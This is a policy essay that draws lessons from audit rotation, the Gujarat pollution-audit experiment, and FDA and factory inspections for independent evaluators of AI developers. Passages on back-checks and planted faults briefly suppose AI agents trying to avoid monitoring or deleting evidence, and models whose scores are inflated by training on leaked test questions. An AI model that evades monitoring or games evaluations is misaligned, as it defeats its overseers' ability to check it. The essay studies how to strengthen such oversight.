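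The PCAOB reconsidered whether to require audit firm rotation in 2011, after its inspectors kept finding auditors who were too enthusiastic about their clients, but it never adopted the requirement. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama, told Treasury & Risk that there was little to gain by moving from partner to firm rotation.

An audit firm's first year with a new client is difficult. In the 431 changes of firm that Gipper and colleagues found in their data, the new firms spent many more hours on the audit for a lower fee, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find faults in their work. The new firms were also more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls. These audits could therefore be more critical of the client but less thorough in other respects.

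*Changing Auditors?* (2025), a post on a corporate law website, gives PCAOB figures for 2005 to 2024. About 3% of companies a year had to reissue their accounts because of a serious error. Just under 30% of these companies had changed auditor in the previous year, although only 11% of all companies do so in an average year. The figures imply that about 8% of companies that had recently changed auditor reissued their accounts, compared with 2.4% of the rest.

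A supporter of rotation could argue that the new auditors found old errors, and an opponent that they made new ones. Troubled companies may also be more likely to change auditors. Most of these changes were voluntary, so we cannot tell from these figures what a compulsory change would do.

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, tested more directly whether new auditors see different things. European auditors must describe the "key audit matters" in their reports, meaning the parts of the accounts that needed the most attention. Across 6,103 yearly reports from 29 countries between 2018 and 2022, these matters changed when a new firm arrived but only slightly when a new partner did. This is the strongest recent evidence that the EU rule produces a fresh view. However, a different list of concerns isn't necessarily better, and a new firm might describe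 the same problem in other words.

As with bank examiners, replacing one person may change less than replacing the organisation. An AI developer that wants evaluators to ask different questions may therefore need to bring in another organisation, though it could keep the first one too.

The EU rule has not solved the shortage of auditors. *EU audit reform* (Gorry, 2024) describes a European Commission report covering 2019 to 2021, which found that a few firms still dominated the market and companies had limited choice. Mandatory rotation can move clients among the same few firms without creating new ones.

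Rotating both partners and firms causes another problem, which EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon* describes in Italy. An Italian firm may serve nine years and a partner seven, so a partner who takes over after a full term has only two years before the firm must leave, and little reason to spend months learning the business. Similarly, an AI rule that replaced individuals every two years and organisations every three would leave the second evaluator only one year. The organisation's limit should therefore be a multiple of the individual's.

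A cooling-off period also needs to be long enough, because a partner who expects to return to a client is still tied to it. China lets partners return after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that those who returned treated their old clients more favourably, judging by how rarely they qualified their approval of the accounts.

### The last year before a successor arrives

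Chinese auditors made more adjustments in a departing partner's last year. A fresh view cannot explain this, because the new partner had not yet taken over. Lennox and colleagues describe a kind of peer review, in which the departing partner knows that someone else will soon go through the work.

Suppose Ruth, an audit partner, has let a retailer value its unsold coats at full price for three years, although nobody will buy them at that price. If she stays for a fourth year, she can let it pass again. But if Martin takes over next year, he will find the valuation in the file, ask who approved it, and perhaps report it to her firm, so Ruth would rather make the retailer correct it now.

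She may also be braver simply because she no longer has to get on with the retailer's finance director next year. The Chinese result does not separate these two explanations, which lead to different advice for AI evaluators. If the successor is what matters, a developer must let the new evaluator read the old one's notes and evidence. If what matters is no longer having to maintain the relationship, a fixed end date might be enough, provided the evaluator's organisation does not expect more work from the developer.

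The American data offer little support for either explanation. Gipper and colleagues found no general improvement in lead partners' last year, when the partners cut their hours. But American partners work under stronger checks every year, so they may have less to correct in their last.

The successor's motives also matter. Martin belongs to Ruth's firm, which would be embarrassed if he exposed her mistake. A successor from a rival firm has no loyalty to Ruth's firm and does not want to be blamed for an inherited error, so firm rotation should put more pressure on the departing auditor.

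### What an auditor must say on leaving

Several laws require a statement when an auditor leaves, and EU law also requires auditors to report some matters to the authorities while they are still auditing the company. These statements and reports are the closest legal parallels to an end-of-contract report, but the audited company can read most of them.

| Document | Who reads it | Does the client see it? |
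|---|---|---|
| US notice of a change of auditor, with the auditor's letter | The SEC and the public | Yes, and it writes the notice |
| UK statement of reasons | The client, its shareholders, the audit regulator and the public | Yes |
| EU handover file | The next auditor | It has seen the reports to its audit committee, but perhaps not the warnings to authorities |
| EU report to supervisors | The authority that supervises the client | Not necessarily, though a bank normally does |

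In the United States, a listed company must announce a change of auditor within four business days. It must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, but need not explain why. It must also describe any serious disagreement from the past two financial years about the accounts or the scope of the audit, even if the two sides later resolved it. The departing auditor then writes a letter to the SEC saying whether it agrees with the company's statement, and the company publishes the letter.

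A similar procedure would suit the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI over access. When the engagement ended, OpenAI would have to describe any serious disagreement about the scope of the work, and Apollo would have to confirm or correct the description. Because both sides would have to complete the form every time, Apollo would not have to choose between silence and a public quarrel.

The weakness is that the auditor knows the company and every possible future client will read the letter. An auditor who disliked a client's attitude but had no formal disagreement can leave without mentioning that attitude.

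Under the UK Companies Act 2006, the departing auditor of a listed company must always state its reasons for leaving. The auditor sends the statement to the company and the audit regulator, and the company must pass it to its shareholders. The statement later goes on the public register. The company can ask a court to stop the wider circulation if the auditor is using the statement to publicise defamatory material.

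Better Regulation's *Article 18 Hand-over file* requires a departing EU auditor to give its successor access to the past reports it made to the client's audit committee and any information it sent to the authorities. The successor therefore learns of earlier warnings, including any that the client never saw. AI evaluation has no equivalent, so a new evaluator may have to learn about the previous evaluator's concerns from the developer.

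Article 12 of the EU audit regulation comes closest to requiring a report hidden from its subject. The auditor of a bank, insurer or listed company must promptly tell the authority supervising the company about a serious breach of the rules governing its business, a serious threat to its survival, or the auditor's refusal to approve its accounts. Reporting in good faith does not breach the auditor's duty of confidentiality.

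Article 12 does not require the auditor to tell the client about a report to the authority, but EU banking law requires auditors to tell a bank's directors at the same time, unless there are compelling reasons not to. The banking rule is a sensible compromise for AI. The developer would normally get a chance to correct a mistake, but an evaluator who feared that the developer would destroy records or punish a source could report only to the authority.

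The duty to report also protects the auditor from looking disloyal to its client, because it can say that the law gave it no choice. EU law also bars a company from dismissing its auditor over a disagreement about accounting or audit methods. An AI developer's contract could include the same protection, although the developer could still let the contract expire.

American auditors have a similar duty, but they tell the client first. An auditor who discovers a serious illegal act informs the company's managers and audit committee. If the company fails to act and the auditor formally reports this to the board, the board has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC. This gives the client a chance to investigate, but also time to prepare its defence.

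All these duties apply only to broken laws, threats to a company's survival, and disputes large enough to affect an auditor's opinion. They would not cover an evaluator's unease about slow answers or carefully chosen interviewees, even though a successor might find it useful to know about.

### Who inspects the auditors

Before 2002, American accountants largely reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created the PCAOB, which inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the auditors. In Gipper and colleagues' data, they found faults in 34% of the inspected audits. This figure does not measure how many accounts were wrong, because inspectors favour risky audits and an auditor can reach the right answer without enough evidence.

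The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in particular audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls confidential for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction by then.

This secrecy gives the accounting firm a reason to fix the problems. It would not help an inspector who was afraid to offend the firm, because the firm reads the criticisms throughout. Anthropic's redactions don't create the same incentive, because Anthropic can keep them in place without fixing anything. An AI regulator could let a developer keep a weakness in its monitoring secret for six months, then publish a description if the developer had not fixed it. Some details might have to stay secret even then, if they would help an attacker.

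Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job there. KPMG used them to improve its files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating by its auditors on training exams. The main harm from the hope of a job at the inspected firm was the disclosure of what inspectors would look at, which would be equally valuable to an AI developer. Repeat factory visits also depend on surprise, because advance knowledge lets the factory prepare.

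Under American law, an accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another senior financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The rule penalises the firm, which loses a client, as well as the employee. Under a similar rule for AI, METR could not evaluate Anthropic for a year if Anthropic hired one of METR's evaluators as its head of safety. Anthropic could then stop an unwelcome organisation from evaluating it by hiring one of that organisation's staff, so it would be better for an AI rule to penalise the developer.

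The PCAOB depends on political support. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, most of which comes from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill.

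## Factory audits with random assignment and secret re-checks

Most research on bank examiners and accountants compares people working under existing rules, so other differences between the companies may explain the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists instead ran an experiment with the state's pollution regulator, changing how a randomly chosen group of industrial plants got their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported that the auditors became much more honest and the plants polluted less.

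### How the old system failed

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The auditor makes three visits of about a day each, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

The court tried to keep these auditors independent. Every team needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could examine the same plant for only three years in a row, while the EU limit for accounting firms is ten years.

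The safeguards did not work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that reported paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Some of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit, according to a longer account of the experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). The regulator distrusted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

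Rotation did not prevent this system from failing, because an audit firm that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win work at another. An AI evaluator that rotates out of Anthropic may similarly want OpenAI to invite it in next.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one.

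At the start of each year, each plant in the reformed system was randomly assigned an auditor and had to use that one. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of research money, and the fee was enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.

Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These unannounced back-checks tested whether the original readings were accurate. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The colleges were licensed to audit a more polluting class of plant and could never audit the plants in the study, so they had no incentive to please those plants in the hope of future work.

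In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges measured.

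### How much more honest the auditors became

The clearest evidence of cheating was in the readings for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as if they had picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

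The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. A standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' compliance rate over the back-checks' rate, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
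| Average under-reporting of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but the remaining cluster of particulate readings shows that some continued.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors volunteering for the reformed system cannot explain the result.

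The auditors became more honest even though the plants could still read their reports. The researchers kept secret only which audits they would re-check. An evaluator may not need to report confidentially if the developer has no control over the evaluator's income and someone else will check the work.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

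The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant emitted more than ten times the limit. Plants apparently cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to severe penalties.

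To test whether extra inspections would help, the researchers also roughly doubled government inspections at a random half of the plants, from two a year to four. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution in their preliminary analysis. They suspected that there were still too many steps between an inspection and any penalty. Giving AI evaluators more access could likewise achieve little if nobody acts on what they find.

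The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they warned that these figures rested on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. In each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no audit report, often without punishment.

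### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the reformed system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and groups that small would not have given a reliable answer.

The parts also depend on one another. With a higher fee alone, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Central payment would do little if plants could still choose lenient auditors. Random assignment would remove that choice, but an auditor could still skip the laboratory tests to save money, or take a bribe. Back-checks alone would catch some false readings, but auditors would still gain customers by being lenient.

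Two findings suggest that checking and paying for accuracy both mattered. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, though the researchers randomly reassigned auditors at the same time, which might explain some of the rise. Audit firms that had recently had a surprise back-check at a plant in the old system also reported more accurately, probably because they realised it could happen again.

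An AI developer that adopted only the convenient parts of the Gujarat model could not claim to be following it. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI paid into a central fund, as Koivula and Tlaie proposed, but still chose their own evaluators. The fund would protect an evaluator's fee only after a developer had chosen that evaluator, and lenient evaluators would still get more work.

Random assignment would also need adjusting for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could each do the same job in three one-day visits, whereas an AI evaluator may need months to understand a developer. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. There are so few AI evaluators that a draw might include only two or three qualified candidates, but the developer still wouldn't control the result.

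### Auditors who return to the same factory

The Gujarat researchers did not test familiarity separately, but *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined it in another kind of factory audit. Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from independent factories use private auditors to check for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings. Missed problems can be deadly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified weeks earlier. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of them.

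The researchers obtained one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. They compared each factory with itself over time. The average audit listed 6.5 violations. If at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer, or about 6.2. When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer, or about 5.9.

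Fewer violations might mean that the factory had improved since the last visit, so the researchers adjusted for whether an audit was a factory's second, third or later one. The auditing company told them that it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and brands usually decided who would pay, so the worst factories probably weren't picking familiar auditors or choosing to pay.

But no one re-checked these audits, so the true number of violations is unknown. A returning auditor might overlook serious problems or just stop recording trivial ones. The study also can't show whether replacing part of a team is enough, because it treated a team with one returning member the same as one in which everyone returned. This matters for METR, which could more easily replace part of its team at Anthropic than all of it.

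Both effects are modest. Teams with more training found more violations, and all-male teams found 5% to 7% fewer than teams that included women. An evaluation organisation that rotated its staff but trained them poorly could miss more problems through poor training than it caught through rotation.

### Repeat visits by medical-device inspectors

A drop in reported violations is ambiguous, so *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined product recalls. It matched 4,767 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of plants that make medical devices for the American market, carried out over seven years, with 2,863 recalls. According to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball argued that recalls are a more objective measure than violations because they are "hard to manipulate".

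An investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted its later recalls well, but repeat inspections by the same investigator predicted them much less well. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma that the risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the investigator concluded (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, the risk was 57% higher after an investigator's third audit of a firm.

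Siemsen thought plants might relax their standards once managers knew the investigator. If so, familiarity changes how the company behaves as well as what the inspector notices. Similarly, Anthropic's staff might become less careful with some records once they learned that METR's team never opened them.

INFORMS, the journal's publisher, announced in *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that rotating investigators could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total. This figure is a projection from past inspections, not the result of a trial. The FDA may have sent the same investigators back to plants that already worried them, in which case the plants' problems would explain both the repeat visits and the recalls. There is also little evidence on long relationships between investigators and plants, because only 285 of the inspections (6%)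 in the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* were an investigator's third or later visit to a plant.

These results support rotation more strongly than the American research on audit partners, who work under closer checks. Rotation may matter most when an inspector works with little supervision, as an evaluator behind an information barrier might.

### Repeating part of an AI evaluator's work

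As in Gujarat, a second team could back-check an AI evaluator by repeating a random sample of its work. Suppose evaluators at the imaginary developer Birch read 2,000 records of what its AI agents did and list every attempt to avoid monitoring. A second team reads a random 400 of these records without seeing the first team's conclusions. If it finds attempts that the first team left out, the first team has to explain why.

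This would have helped the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where AI agents read most of the transcripts and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time.

A 20% sample works less well for rare events than for pollution, which every plant emits. If only 20 of Birch's 2,000 records contain an attempt to avoid monitoring, the sample will include about four of them. If the first team left out half of the attempts, the second team would find about two omissions, which might be honest mistakes. The second team could catch more omissions by drawing extra records from the kinds of work where an agent has the most reason to hide something.

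Repeating tests of a model raises a different problem, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model helps with a dangerous request in 5% of attempts and two honest teams each try 100 times, one could easily see two successes and the other eight. The teams would need to run each test many times and agree in advance how large a difference is suspicious. Birch would also have to keep the exact version of the model, along with its tools and safeguards, until the second team had finished.

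### Planting faults for the evaluator to find

Another kind of back-check would be to plant hidden faults in the evidence and see whether the evaluator reports them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which proposed that an employer secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. In Gujarat, pollution already varied enough for ordinary back-checks to test the auditors without such changes.

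At Birch, an outside body could design the faults, and one or two Birch employees could insert them. They might put a false gap in a copy of the monitoring logs, or add a fictional transcript in which an agent deletes evidence. Birch has to know about the fake faults, because its staff might otherwise act on a false record. The evaluators know only that some faults are fake.

Planted faults also give a rough estimate of what the evaluators miss. If the outside body hides 20 faults and the evaluators report 15 of them, they have found 75%. If they also report 30 real faults, there may be about 40 real ones, since 30 is 75% of 40. This calculation works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and people who invent faults will tend to invent the kinds they already know about.

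The method also makes it risky for an evaluator to suppress a finding to spare Birch embarrassment, because the finding may be one of the planted faults. For this to work, the evaluators must send their findings to the outside body before discussing them with Birch, and the outside body must hold a sealed list of the planted faults. Otherwise Birch could dismiss a real fault as a planted one.

Birch could still cheat by telling a friendly evaluator where to look. KPMG's use of leaked inspection lists shows how valuable such a tip can be. The outside body could reduce this risk by planting some faults itself in the evaluators' copies of records, after telling Birch the general plan but not the details.

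### Judgements that a second team cannot settle

Gujarat's back-checks worked because everyone agreed on how to measure pollution. The auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures at the same outlets, so a large and consistent gap between their readings pointed to false reporting. Many of an AI evaluator's most important conclusions are not based on a comparable measurement.

| Evaluator's task | Possible back-check | What would suggest poor work |
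|---|---|---|
| Run a test on a model | Repeat it on the same version | A score too different to be chance |
| Search agents' transcripts for misconduct | Read a random sample again | Clear cases missing from the first report |
| Check that monitoring was on | Plant a gap in a copy of the logs | Failure to report the gap |
| Judge whether the overall risk is low | Give another team the same evidence | Ignored evidence or faulty reasoning, but not disagreement alone |

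METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came with wide uncertainty, so a second team's estimate of 2.5 times would not show that METR had been careless or lenient. The second team could still check whether METR had copied the data correctly, left out an important document, or stated its uncertainty fairly.

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be dangerous where their work is a matter of judgement. While auditors in Gujarat earned more for matching a measurement, evaluators would be rewarded for matching another team's opinion, which would give both teams a reason to choose the conventional answer. Bonuses should therefore depend only on tasks with a clear right answer, such as finding planted faults.

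Developers would also have to admit the second team. Gujarat's regulator could close plants, but Anthropic and OpenAI can turn auditors away, and each additional person who reads their records makes a leak of trade secrets more likely. If the second team had to negotiate access each time, the first would probably learn of the re-check beforehand. A developer could avoid this by giving standing access to a few people from a body that does not compete for evaluation work, such as Britain's AISI, and letting them draw their own sample from the stored records.

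## Whether a report hidden from its subject is more reliable

A second team can reread the records an evaluator used, but it cannot repeat a conversation or watch how managers behaved six months earlier. Others learn of suspicions based on such things only if the evaluator is willing to write them down. A report that the developer cannot read is meant to make evaluators more willing to do so.

### Proposals for AI

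Nobody appears to have publicly proposed that AI evaluators write an end-of-contract report that the developer cannot read. Under the closest plans, a government would see more than the public does, but the developer would also see the findings.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, give the most detailed of these plans in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They assume that evaluators share their full private findings with the developer's staff before publishing anything. A serious or unresolved concern would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. The evaluator could write a "tailored, largely unredacted report" for the government. The contract would define in advance which cases qualified, which government body would receive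 the report, and what the evaluator would still have to leave out.

The developer would therefore usually hear the complaint before the government did. Charnock and colleagues also left the government out of the arrangements they wanted developers to adopt now, because they expected its involvement to be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary. In the meantime, they wanted contracts to preserve evaluators' right to blow the whistle.

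Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) made an earlier argument for keeping something from developers, namely the evaluators' questions. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, they argued that evaluators need privacy as much as model owners do. In their definition of the problem, the model owner M has a set of information it wants to keep private, P(M), and a set it needs from the evaluator, R(M). The evaluator E likewise has P(E) and R(E). If P(M) and R(E) overlap, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, such as the model's training data. If P(E) and R(M) also overlap, the privacy problem is mutual.

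Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions that test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. If the evaluator sends them through the developer's connection, the developer can record them and train its next model on them, which would make later scores mean little. Some developers promise not to keep such data, but the evaluator can't easily verify this. The developer also has a reason to watch the testing, since it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling information securely.

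Bucknall and colleagues compared the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening. They suggested using a neutral intermediary that could see both sides' information, or technical methods to hide each side's secrets from the other. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot of the technical approach, in which the evaluator could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and Google could not see the test questions.

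One objection is that developers can help evaluators who are open with them. After reading an audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues replied that developers could provide most of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would be more independent.

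Bucknall and colleagues thought evaluators might keep test data, methods and measures private. They did not include conclusions, although their definition could cover a suspicion that an evaluator wants to hide and a developer wants to know. Hiding a test makes the result more accurate because the developer can't prepare for it, whereas hiding a conclusion can only change what the evaluator dares to write. The evidence on whether it does comes from outside AI.

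### References, Airbnb reviews and garment workers

Ceci and Peters (1984), in *Letters of Reference*, had final-year undergraduates pose as applicants to graduate school and ask their faculty advisers for letters. Advisers wrote more favourably when the student would be able to read the letter. The study was small, and its result may not apply to evaluators, who may soften a report because they fear losing access, whereas an adviser may soften a letter out of kindness.

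Secrecy also affects the reader. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Tips* advises students to give up their right to see their recommendation letters, because graduate schools trust the honesty of a letter more when the applicant hasn't read it. Similarly, an official might trust a reassuring report about Anthropic more if Anthropic couldn't read it, even if the evaluator would have written the same report had it been open.

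On Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other, the fear is closer to an evaluator's. A guest who complains about a dirty kitchen may get a bad review in return, and Holtz and Fradkin point out in *Tit for Tat?* that a bad review can make it harder for a person to use the platform later. In May 2014 Airbnb began testing a remedy across the platform, hiding some users' reviews until both sides had written and showing others' immediately, as before. That July it adopted a version for everyone in which reviews appeared once both sides had submitted them or 14 days had passed since the guest left.

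Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that hiding the reviews reduced both retaliation and the exchange of compliments, and that ratings fell. People also wrote more reviews, perhaps because they were curious about what the other side had said. But Fradkin acknowledged in Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the researchers could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples, so there is no evidence that the franker reviews led people to make better bookings.

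Harsher reviews are not always more accurate. *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) describes another Airbnb experiment, run from 2014 to 2016, in which the company offered guests an incentive to review places that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews were more negative than ordinary ones but less closely related to the quality of the place, and guests ended up with worse matches. An AI regulator that received more criticism in confidential reports would still need to check whether it was right.

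Airbnb hid each review only until the other side could no longer respond to it. Transluce and OpenAI could copy this. Transluce would give a third party its report, OpenAI would give that third party its decision on the next contract, and each would read the other's document on the same day. OpenAI could not then punish a harsh report by withholding that contract. But it could still withhold the one after, whereas an Airbnb guest and host may never deal with each other again.

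Garment workers in Bangladesh have more to fear from the people they report. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, worked with a large clothing manufacturer to survey its workers by telephone about threats and harassment. They randomly varied how the survey protected the workers. Some workers answered the questions without added protection, while for others the researchers automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a manager who saw a complaint could not tell whether the worker had made it.

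The researchers knew how many random complaints to expect, so they could subtract them and estimate how many workers had really complained.

| Behaviour | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Workers reporting it when some complaints were random |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | About 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | About 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | About 7% |

Two milder measures, having the interviewer try to build rapport with the worker and not recording the worker's team in the survey, made no significant difference. The effective measure let workers deny having complained. An evaluator whose report is secret but whose authorship is obvious may therefore have less protection than the word "confidential" suggests.

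The survey could not show whether each complaint was true, and the reference-letter study could not show which letters described the students most accurately. In all three experiments, people became more critical when they had less to fear from the subject. None of the experiments showed directly that readers reached better conclusions, and none involved experts judging a complicated organisation.

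### What a reader should conclude from each kind of report

Some invented figures illustrate how candour would affect a reader's conclusions. Suppose evaluators complete 1,000 engagements, and the developer has a serious problem in 200 of them. The evaluators correctly suspect a problem in 160 of those 200 (80%) and wrongly suspect one in 40 of the other 800 (5%).

If the developer will read the report, the evaluators pass on only 40% of their suspicions. The recipient gets 64 correct warnings and 16 mistaken ones. The other 920 reports are clean, but 136 of them concern a developer with a serious problem. A clean report should therefore lower the recipient's estimate of the chance of a serious problem only from 20% to about 15% (136 out of 920).

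If the developer cannot read the report, the evaluators pass on 90% of their suspicions, and the recipient gets 144 correct warnings and 36 mistaken ones. Of the 820 clean reports, 56 concern a developer with a serious problem, so a clean report now lowers the chance of one to about 7%.

Warnings are right 80% of the time whether the subject can see them (64 out of 80) or not (144 out of 180), because fear suppressed correct and mistaken suspicions in the same proportion.

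Secrecy makes clean reports more informative, but warnings are more reliable when the developer can read the report and reply to it. Suppose the developer's explanations cut false suspicions from 5% to 2% of the engagements without a problem. The evaluators would then have 16 mistaken suspicions and would report about six of them, along with the 64 correct ones, so a warning would now be right about 91% of the time.

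These results depend heavily on how afraid evaluators are to report openly. If they already disclosed 80% of their suspicions in open reports, there would be about a 9% chance of a problem after a clean report, and secrecy would reduce this only to 7%. Nobody has measured how much secrecy changes what AI evaluators report. METR has admitted softening its reports, but it has also openly criticized Anthropic.

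Fear may also filter out some mistaken warnings, because an evaluator who expects an angry reply will probably drop the weakest suspicions first. Suppose evaluators writing openly pass on 40% of their correct suspicions but only 20% of their mistaken ones. Then 89% of their warnings would be correct, even without a reply from the developer. If secrecy led them to pass on 90% of both kinds, the figure would fall to 80%.

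### How a developer can identify the author

Never acting on a confidential report would fully protect its author but make the report useless. Once the authority acts, the developer can look for clues about the report in what the authority asks about and when.

Suppose Iris has spent nine months as an evaluator at Birch and is the only outsider who studied how Birch records its safety failures. If an official asks for those records two weeks after she leaves, Birch will know that she reported on them. Even if six people had studied the records, Birch would know which organisation employed them and could decline to invite that organisation back. Other developers might also hear about the report.

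Requiring every evaluator to write a report doesn't solve the problem, because Birch will expect silence after a clean one.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an official who wants to act on a witness's reports when the suspect can threaten to punish the witness. If the official acts after every report and never without one, the suspect always knows when the witness has talked, which makes the threat very effective. The official therefore has to respond less predictably and sometimes act without a report.

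An authority overseeing AI developers could add random inquiries to those prompted by confidential reports. If it asked Birch each year about ten subjects chosen at random and two drawn from confidential reports, an inquiry would be weak evidence that somebody had complained. The authority would also have to ask broadly, because a request for all of the past year's failure records protects Iris better than a request for the three that worried her. Broad requests and random inquiries take up Birch's staff time, and the authority needs enough experts to read what it receives.

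The authority could also add noise to the reports themselves, as the researchers did in Bangladesh. This works best with yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the developer withhold relevant records?", because a computer can change a "no" to a "yes" but can't easily invent a convincing written accusation.

The noise makes reports less informative. If a computer turned a random fifth of the 820 clean reports in the earlier example into warnings, the authority would receive 344 warnings, and only about 45% of them would concern a developer with a serious problem. A developer with a clean report would still have a 7% chance of having a serious problem. A warning this weak could justify a closer look at the developer, but not a fine. And if protecting authors required the authority to ignore some genuine warnings, it might ignore one about an imminent catastrophe.

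Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed a different protection in *Information Escrows*. A person who suspects wrongdoing gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary, with instructions to forward it only if somebody else complains about the same person, so nobody has to accuse first or alone.

Apollo and METR could use such an escrow at OpenAI, where both seem to be studying the same training run. If each deposited a suspicion that OpenAI had left out relevant transcripts, the intermediary would forward both. Agreement also makes a warning more convincing. Suppose three evaluators independently examined the same evidence, with the error rates and candour of the earlier example. If the intermediary forwarded a complaint only when at least two agreed, a warning would be right about 97% of the time.

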